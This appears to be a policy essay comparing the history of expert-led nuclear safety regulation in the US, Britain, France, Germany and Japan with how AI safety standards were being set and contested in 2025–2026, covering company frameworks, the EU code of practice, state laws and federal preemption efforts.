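On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gave the NRC nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it. The new rules would require the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. To enforce these deadlines, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the agency charges applicants.

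In the order, Trump also stated that the linear no-threshold model lacks a "sound scientific basis" and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". He told the agency to cut the Safeguards Committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows, and to have the committee concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had abolished the AEC largely because one agency could not do both. However, the White House had some legal support for the change, because Congress had told the NRC in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

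### What the NRC had adopted by December 2026

In March 2026 the NRC said it was on target to meet the November deadline for its rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By May its chairman, Ho Nieh, had conceded that some rules would be late. He blamed the number of public comments and the need for White House review, according to Power Magazine. In September he told Reuters that the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

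When the deadline passed, many smaller rules were finished, but the most important ones were still pending. The scheduled dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), as of 1 September.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory licensing hearings | More flexible procedures in force since 15 May |
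| Evidence from government test reactors | Final rule announced on 22 October |
| Safeguards Committee | Rule published on 17 November, due to take effect on 1 February 2027 |
| Small factory-built "microreactors" | Proposed in May, final rule scheduled for January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed in July, final rule scheduled for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July, final rule scheduled for February 2027 |
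| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July, final rule scheduled for February 2027 |

On radiation, the NRC followed only half of the president's lead. Its proposal keeps the linear no-threshold model and the dose limits, as AIP reported, but drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", which grew out of the AEC's "as low as practicable" of 1970. The NRC would instead require a "graded approach", with more protective measures as workers' doses approach the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Nieh's defence of the change: "We're just removing the ambiguity." Doses could drift up towards the limits, though the NRC expects industry practice and its remaining rules to prevent this.

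The combination is hard to defend scientifically. If every dose carries some risk, as the NRC still assumes, it makes sense to avoid even doses below the limit when that is cheap. There is still a practical case for the combination, because "reasonably" is vague and a company designing a new reactor can't be sure when it has done enough.

The NRC also softened the order's instructions on test reactors. Trump had told the agency to look "solely" at new risks when the Department of Energy or the military had already tested a design. Under the final rule, applicants may use the government's data but must still show that they meet all the NRC's requirements and identify where the commercial plant differs from the test reactor in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed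 under the order.

### A smaller job for the Safeguards Committee

The Safeguards Committee lost more. The law requires it to review new reactors and proposed safety standards, and over the decades the NRC had given it other work. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article that welcomes the change, describes the new rule. The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend the life of existing plants, of which the NRC expects 85. Its reports will leave out subjects such as security and off-site emergency planning. It will also need the commissioners' approval to begin a general study of its own.

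Gayed considers the old arrangement a second regulator that rechecked the NRC staff's work. The savings are modest, at an estimated 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each extension. Committee chairman Greg Halnon supported the rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) and said it reflected the committee's mission.

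Sparing scarce experts routine paperwork is reasonable, but limiting the studies they can start themselves is riskier. The committee's 1966 warning about meltdowns went beyond the two plants the AEC had asked it to review, and the AEC could not stop the members from studying the question.

The rule was not yet final in early December. The public could comment until 17 December, and significant objections would force the NRC to withdraw it.

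### Was the regulator the problem?

The White House's main evidence is that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, while only two of those it has authorised since have entered commercial service. The order blames the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks and ignoring the downsides of doing so, including the pollution from whatever people burn instead. As an example, Weart told the workshop that after Fukushima, governments around the world shut reactors down and utilities burned more fossil fuel, which by one estimate contributed to some 30,000 early deaths from air pollution.

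That argument is serious and applies to any safety standard, because a rule that prevents a small risk can leave people with a larger one. The comparison of 133 with two is weaker evidence. Wellock told the workshop that most rejected or closed plants failed for economic reasons, with frequent cost overruns. The NRC licensed the two new reactors, AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2012. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original cost and years late, with most of the delay coming after the licence.

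The NRC has become faster. It reviewed a construction permit for TerraPower, a company developing a sodium-cooled reactor, in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In an NRC press release (2026), Nieh called the order "the catalyst" for the agency's recent results. The Alliance partly credits "mundane but important practices" such as good project management and clear communication. Those practices would not have required reconsidering the Safeguards Committee or the limits on radiation.

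### Was it still independent?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. It complained, among other things, that the agency must now submit its rules to the White House for review. A separate order in February 2025 introduced this requirement, which had applied to cabinet departments since 1993. Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

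Nieh rejected the charge. He told Murphy that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, like other executive agencies, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He added that the NRC would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which challenged the AEC in the 1970s, told AIP that the NRC had written the new rules without first publishing a regulatory basis, the document in which it normally sets out the evidence for a change. Nieh has responded to a different complaint, that the short deadlines meant rushed analysis. According to Power Magazine, he said much of the technical basis had been in development for more than a decade. If so, the NRC should have been able to publish a regulatory basis easily.

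Some supporters of reform were uneasy too. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance praised the NRC's progress in testimony to Congress but also stressed the need to protect "regulatory integrity and public trust" (Greenwald, 2026). Her organisation separately asked the NRC to keep the Safeguards Committee's collective deliberations open to the public under its new meeting rules.

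## Did expert-led regulation fare better in other countries?

Britain, France, Germany and Japan also left their first reactor standards to small groups of experts. Their experience helps show whether the American experts lost control because of the AEC's mistakes or because any such system would have broken down.

### Britain after Windscale

In October 1957 a military reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. By an early estimate, the fire released 20,000 curies of iodine-131. Nobody had set an emergency limit for iodine in milk, so within days health physicists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, worked out a limit of 0.1 microcurie per litre. Officials then banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* gives an estimate of at least 100 deaths.

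Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, led the committee that investigated the Windscale nuclear accident. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the journal record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The government published a summary but kept the full report secret until January 1988. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the government told members that civil power stations could not have this type of accident. One member asked for a "completely independent committee" of scientists.

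The government had already been considering an independent inspectorate, and the fire hastened its creation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*. Parliament passed the necessary law in 1959, but it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, so the new inspectors had no power over Windscale. They gained power over fuel plants in 1970 and over the Authority's other sites in the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*.

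In 1960 ministers added an advisory committee under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck. They wanted members whose views on safety "would be acknowledged as carrying the greatest weight" (Hansard, 1960).

The inspectors were willing to use their power. In the early 1970s they stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the state-owned utility a great deal. To avoid more such surprises, the utility began to submit a preliminary safety report before building.

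### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Atomic Energy Authority, proposed that reviewers stop dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones and use a line on a graph instead. The line showed how often an accident releasing a given amount of iodine-131 could acceptably happen, and larger releases had to be rarer.

The slope of the line determined how much rarer. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, explain that Farmer used a slope of −1.5 on a logarithmic graph, which means:

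acceptable frequency = constant ÷ (size of release)^1.5

So a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which required it to be only ten times rarer. The table compares the two slopes, using an invented starting point of one 1,000-curie release every 1,000 years.

| Size of release | Farmer's slope: once in | Average release per year | Later slope: once in | Average release per year |
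|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curies | 1,000 years | 1 curie | 1,000 years | 1 curie |
| 10,000 curies | 32,000 years | 0.3 curies | 10,000 years | 1 curie |
| 100,000 curies | 1 million years | 0.1 curies | 100,000 years | 1 curie |

The later slope allows large and small accidents to contribute equally to the average, while Farmer's slope requires extra protection against large ones. An engineer can calculate where a reactor falls on the graph, but choosing the slope means deciding whether one disaster is worse than many small accidents that do the same total harm.

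Farmer also suggested a target of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. Beattie (1975) calculated that if a reactor stayed within the line, even the most exposed person's risk would be negligible. But the line limited the curies released rather than the deaths caused, and the same release does more harm near a city. In 1978 G. H. Kinchin, also of the Authority, proposed limits on deaths instead. He thought the risk of early death from 100 British reactors should be roughly comparable to the risk from meteorites. He would accept a chance of delayed death 30 times higher than the chance of immediate death, because he thought dying in ten years' time was preferable to dying today. The public might well have agreed with that judgment, but nobody had consulted them.

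### What would the public tolerate?

The state utility's application to build an American-style reactor at Sizewell, on the east coast of England, led to a public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield. The inquiry sat for 340 days in the 1980s and examined the inspectors' work as well as the reactor. Laurence Williams, a later chief inspector, told a conference that "the requirement to explain what we did and why we did it" had considerably improved the inspectors' decision-making.

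Layfield approved the station but found that the public had too little information to understand how the inspectors judged safety. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then ran the inspectorate, to publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) was the result. HSE invited comments, published them all, and revised the document in 1992 after another inquiry. It set out four levels of yearly risk of death:

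- 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers should bear.
- 1 in 10,000 was the most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant.
- 1 in 100,000 was the benchmark for a new nuclear power station.
- At 1 in a million, the risk was broadly acceptable, and it would be unreasonable to consider further improvements that cost money.

Between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, a company had to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE based the workers' limit on the risk that people in the riskiest ordinary jobs already accepted. It set the public's limit at a tenth of that, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The benchmark for new stations came from Michael Barnes, who ran the second inquiry.

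HSE called such judgements "not matters for experts alone" and left Parliament and the public to weigh the risks against the benefits of nuclear power. Officials still chose the numbers, but they explained them in ordinary language, and outsiders could argue with each step of the reasoning.

HSE was also open about how easily its estimates could change. In 1988, with little allowance for human error, it calculated that 20 modern reactors were about a tenth as likely to cause a major accident as the oil and gas plants at Canvey Island, near London. By 1992, after allowing more for human error, it had concluded that 20 to 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance as Canvey of killing several hundred people.

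### Who should define tolerable risk?

Sizewell B opened in 1995, and Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since. In 2025 the government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to find out how far regulation was to blame. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton found an excellent safety record but also extreme caution, which he attributed to a system that punishes regulators for failure and cannot reward them for success. His 47 recommendations included a commission to settle disputes between regulators. He also wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define tolerable risk.

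The UK government had accepted the recommendations in principle in November 2025. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, set out its plans to implement them by the end of 2027. It criticised the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, for a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government said such a low target led to costly upgrades with no health benefit.

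The target of 0.002 rem matches HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of risk, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, it gives each person a yearly risk of 1 in a million. Like the NRC, the government has kept the linear no-threshold model, so it can argue only that the benefit is too small to justify the cost. HSE's policy supports that argument, at least for risks already below the target.

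The plans would also give the ONR a legal objective to further the government's goals for growth, climate and national security. This is milder than the AEC's double duty, because the ONR would not develop or own reactors, but the objective could still put pressure on inspectors to approve reactors. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, barristers at 39 Essex Chambers expect that some risks that would now stop an application may become acceptable.

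Fingleton's idea of letting the government define tolerable risk has a democratic rationale, since ministers, unlike inspectors, answer to voters. However, the government asked an independent panel of experts to write the definitions and report by June 2026. According to a think-tank assessment reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), some of the work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September, and only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. Meanwhile, the ONR consulted the public on its own assessment principles and planned to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, 2026).

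British openness has not made nuclear power popular. In a survey for *Nuclear options*, a report by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, about half the public viewed nuclear power positively, but only 26 percent would accept a reactor nearby.

### France and "French cooking"

France has a long tradition of detailed written law, but for decades it regulated reactors largely through discussion. Mangeon and Pallez (*Supplely regulating nuclear risks*, 2018) studied about 300 documents from 1960 to 1985 to find out why. The country's atomic energy commission, the CEA, developed weapons and reactors, and until the mid-1970s it was the only source of expertise on nuclear risk. The state-owned utility, EDF, operated the power reactors.

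The CEA set up a safety commission in 1960, and EDF submitted its first safety report two years later. When the two organisations could not agree, the government brought in the Ministry of Industry. By 1972 this arrangement had become the Permanent Group, where officials, CEA experts and industry engineers discussed each reactor until they reached a consensus. People in the field called this method "technical dialogue", or "French cooking". Most of the participants had similar training, and some had worked for more than one of the organisations. The regulator created in 1973 had its first offices at the CEA's research centre.

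France had few written rules, and EDF wrote some of them itself. For its first American-style reactors, at Fessenheim and Bugey, EDF agreed with the safety authorities to apply American regulations, and it modeled Fessenheim on a plant in Pennsylvania. France's closed system was therefore using standards that Americans were arguing about in public.

The French government launched a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. Opponents protested, and in 1977 a demonstrator died in a clash with police at the site of the Superphénix breeder reactor. In 1981 President Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. But the programme continued, and by 1985 EDF was running or building 56 of the 58 reactors it would operate in 2016.

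The system opened up slowly. French officials had played down the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, which damaged public trust. In 2002 the government moved the safety experts out of the CEA and into a new institute, whose duties included informing the public, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. An independent regulator and a transparency law followed in 2006, according to the history published by the regulator, ASN. In January 2025 the state merged the institute into the regulator. Before the merger, Lorino (2024) asked in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* whether French nuclear safety was taking a democratic step backwards.

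France has avoided an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, although fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980. The technical dialogue relied on the industry to report honestly, but in 2016 the manufacturer Areva disclosed irregularities, some decades old, in the quality records of its Creusot foundry.

### Germany goes to court

West Germany had more formal institutions. The federal government appointed a Reactor Safety Commission of outside experts in 1958, and in 1972 it set up the Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA) to write detailed technical rules. Manufacturers, operators, government authorities, technical inspection bodies and a mixed group that included trade unions each held a fifth of the seats. A rule needed a five-sixths majority, so any group that voted together could block it. This encouraged compromise, but it also let manufacturers or operators veto a standard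 they disliked.

German law required protection in line with "the state of science and technology", which gave citizens a standard to argue over in court. In 1972 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the Atomic Energy Act's purpose of protection took priority over its purpose of promoting nuclear power. The US Congress assigned those two functions to separate agencies in 1974.

In the most famous case, thousands of protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor in 1975 at Wyhl, a village near the French border. Two years later a court in Freiburg revoked the building permit because the plant had no extra barrier in case the pressure vessel burst. The American Safeguards Committee had worried about the same danger in 1965. A higher court reversed the decision in 1982, and in 1985 the Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the licensing authority's scientific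 assessment with their own. By then the project had lost its political support, and the plant was never built.

In its 1978 ruling on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to make the fundamental decision to use nuclear power, but could let the executive set and update technical requirements. Citizens had to accept any risk beyond the limits of "practical reason". The ruling gave experts a secure role but confirmed that the choice to use nuclear power was political.

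Germany's Greens entered parliament in 1983 and the federal government in 1998, and a law to phase out nuclear power followed in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government postponed the phase-out in 2010 but reversed course after Fukushima. It consulted the Reactor Safety Commission, which found the German plants fairly robust, and a separate ethics commission, which recommended closing them within ten years. The last three plants closed in April 2023. Germany never had a major reactor accident, so a failure of the technical standards did not cause the loss of public consent.

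### Japan and the warnings about Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials often took jobs in the industry after retiring, and regulators relied on the utilities for technical knowledge. Opponents sued over individual plants starting in the 1970s, but in 1992 the Supreme Court upheld the permit for the Ikata plant and largely deferred to the experts who had reviewed it. The government paid generous subsidies to towns that accepted reactors.

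In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional society, published a method for estimating tsunami heights. Utility employees sat on the committee that wrote it. The method gave a maximum height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). In 2008 TEPCO staff used a government earthquake forecast to calculate a height of 15.7 metres. Managers asked the society to study the question further. TEPCO told the regulator about the higher figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

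Parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. It held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that:

- the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant;
- regulators had told utilities they need not plan for a long loss of power, and had asked them to write the justification;
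- regulators had not passed on American precautions, introduced after the attacks of September 2001, that might have prevented the accident.

The commission described this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. In the preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American specialist on Japanese politics, objected that blaming culture excused the people who had made the decisions. His objection seems right, because the commission had documented specific choices that officials could have made differently.

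In 2012, Japan's government replaced the regulator with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Each reactor needed the new regulator's approval under stricter rules before it could restart. Public consent returned slowly, and several plants stayed shut for more than a decade.

### Standards without a world regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that some people now propose as a model for AI, also relies on experts to write its safety standards. Its staff propose a document to a committee of specialists, mostly senior regulators nominated by governments. If the committee and a higher commission agree, staff and outside consultants write a draft. Member states usually get 120 days to comment, and then the draft goes back to the committee and the commission. The Board of Governors approves the basic principles and the requirements,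 and the director general can issue the more detailed guides.

These standards bind the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists. Otherwise, countries can decide whether to adopt them, because governments have insisted on keeping responsibility for safety within their own borders. Voluntary standards are easier to agree on, and countries with little experience can copy them instead of developing their own. But a government can praise a standard without enforcing it.

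After Chernobyl, countries negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty for civil nuclear power plants on land, and adopted it in 1994. Each member must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator whose functions are effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. The treaty relies on members reporting on their plants every three years and questioning one another, and it contains no fines or numerical limits on accidents. The UK government's second report, for example, included answers to written questions about its first and extracts from HSE's tolerability policy.

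International peer review did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s, but its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An IAEA team visited in 2007 and asked Japan to clarify the roles of its two main safety bodies, but considered the regulator effectively independent. The reviewers mainly looked at how the system worked on paper and what officials told them, which made regulatory capture hard to detect.

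### What explains the differences?

| | Britain | France | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standards | State experts and inspectors | The CEA, EDF and ministry officials | Expert commissions and the KTA | Government advisers and engineering societies |
| How open the process was | Mostly closed until the inquiries of the 1980s | Mostly closed until the 2000s | Expert drafting, with permits open to challenge in court | Lawsuits allowed, but close private ties with industry |
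| When political contest came | Briefly in 1957, then from the late 1970s | 1970s, with little effect on the standards | 1970s | Local from the 1970s, national after 2011 |
| Safety | Windscale, then no comparable accident | Two partial fuel meltdowns, no large release | No major accident | Three meltdowns at Fukushima |
| Public consent | Divided | Enough to complete the programme | Lost, with the last reactors closed in 2023 | Collapsed in 2011 and recovered slowly |

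Political stability is poor evidence that a system is safe. Closed expert control kept nuclear regulation politically stable for decades in both France and Japan, but in Japan it also led to regulatory capture, which outsiders could not easily see until the Fukushima accident.

France's safety record is too short to prove that its experts were better. French reactors have run for roughly 2,500 reactor-years. If major accidents happened there at the world rate of about one per 7,000 reactor-years, France would still have had a 70 percent chance of avoiding one.

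Regulatory capture does not fully explain Fukushima either. The same regulator oversaw the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Onagawa survived largely because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, after one of its engineers insisted on a high site. The weak regulator left safety to each company's judgement, and Onagawa's owner showed much better judgement than Fukushima's.

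State ownership explains some of the French programme's speed, since the government could order one utility to build dozens of similar reactors, but it doesn't explain safety very well. Britain also had a state utility, yet British inspectors were willing to stop the work at Hartlepool. Japan's utilities were private and had at least as much influence over their regulator as EDF had over France's. British inspectors later oversaw both private and state-owned operators, according to a 2005 UK government report. As the companies cut staff and used more contractors, the inspectors introduced a licence condition to control such changes. Both kinds of owner need a regulator that can refuse them, because a private owner may be tempted to save money and a state owner to meet a political target.

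Electoral systems matter more for public consent. The German Greens won 5.6 percent of the vote in 1983 and got seats under proportional representation. The British Greens won about 15 percent in the 1989 European election and got none, because Britain then elected its members in single-seat constituencies. But German courts were hearing nuclear cases well before the Greens entered parliament. French Greens also got Superphénix closed after 1997 under a majority voting system, by making an electoral pact with the Socialists, so proportional representation is not a small party's only route to power.

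Four countries are too few to separate all these causes, and each country learned from the others' accidents. Still, Britain's experience shows that expert regulation can survive openness. Its inspectors had to justify their methods at Sizewell, published clearer standards as a result, and kept their authority. Japan's regulators faced much less pressure to explain why a long loss of power was not worth planning for.

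## Who sets AI safety standards now, and has the political contest begun?

In December 2026, AI companies were still writing most of the standards for judging whether their own models were safe. Governments had mainly required the companies to publish those standards and follow them. No American law gave any agency the AEC's power to refuse a licence. But politicians had been fighting over AI safety for more than two years, first in the states and then in Congress, which was now debating whether to create that power.

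### Who writes what

The basic document is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states what safeguards a model requires if it has certain capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. These promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are not legally binding.

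Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share what they learn about testing models and managing risk. It publishes technical reports but, unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, does not inspect or grade its members.

Governments have their own specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent and cannot block a release. The American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted. NIST also publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which applies to a bank's lending software as well as to a frontier model.

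The European Union has gone further with its AI Act of 2024, which requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most powerful general-purpose models but leaves most of the method open. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that would supply the missing detail. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI. About a thousand companies, academics and campaigners took part, and the Commission published the code in July 2025.

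The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The arrangement resembles the way American regulators turned ASME's boiler codes into law, except that engineers had decades of experience with boilers before the codes became compulsory.

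| Text or body | Who takes part | Main content | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer's own staff | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with matching safeguards | Not by themselves |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Member companies | Shared methods for testing and managing risk | No |
| British and American AI institutes | Government scientists, with companies' consent | Tests of models and advice on testing | No |
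| NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) | NIST staff, after public comment | A general procedure for finding, measuring and reducing risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | Delegates from national standards bodies, many of them from industry | A management system that auditors can certify | Only through a contract or a law |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Thirteen independent experts and about 1,000 participants | A safety framework, risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports | Signing is optional, but the AI Act stands behind it |
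| California's SB 53 (2025) | The state legislature | Duties to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents | Yes |

### One threshold, from company policy to law

Most frameworks include a threshold for help with biological weapons. In the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy then required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

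Anthropic first applied those protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had.

The European code turns this practice into a general procedure. For every model covered, a company that signs the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company defines measurable tiers for each risk, mostly based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.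 The code leaves the company to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, though the Commission's AI Office can question that decision.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and involves one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the company decides which test result would show that a model poses such a risk.

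A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with a loose threshold may therefore comply more easily than one with a strict threshold.

In the 1950s the AEC copied the radiation committee's number into its regulations, and every licensee had to meet the same limit. The AI laws have copied the form of the experts' standard but let each company set its own numbers. This is understandable, because there is no agreed unit for dangerous capability, as the roentgen was for radiation. Leaving the numbers to companies also explains why legislators could agree on the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though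 the federal government had turned against state regulation.

### The states and the fight to override them

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt became SB 53. It was one of 1,071 AI bills that MultiState was tracking across all fifty states in 2025, according to its *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), though most of them had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

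New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it an "eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, a threshold that excluded nearly every start-up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

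In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to block state AI regulation for ten years through a moratorium in President Trump's budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply to receive certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill, according to the campaign group TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025).

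Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states kept their laws.

The next attempt to limit state regulation of AI offered safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* lists independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection among the draft's other provisions.

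Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed parts of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it. The sponsors soon moved in that direction by introducing the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with four more sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

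### What the White House did

The Trump administration had spent months playing down the security risks of AI. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. By the summer the government had a framework for examining new models before release but had not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which even the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. Companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run them, could not tell whether they were eligible. Some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" rivals.

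Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was in the Detroit case, because a report on how a model helps with hacking could help hackers. This explains why the government might withhold test results, but not why it would withhold the rules of the review.

The public part of the policy was much gentler. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that matched Trump's order the same day replacing the term "AI" in official documents. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the accord, they declared every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out the four practices they endorsed:

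- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check whether models meet safety requirements, and block cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to verify that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and act on the auditor's reports.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without saying what they might contain. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

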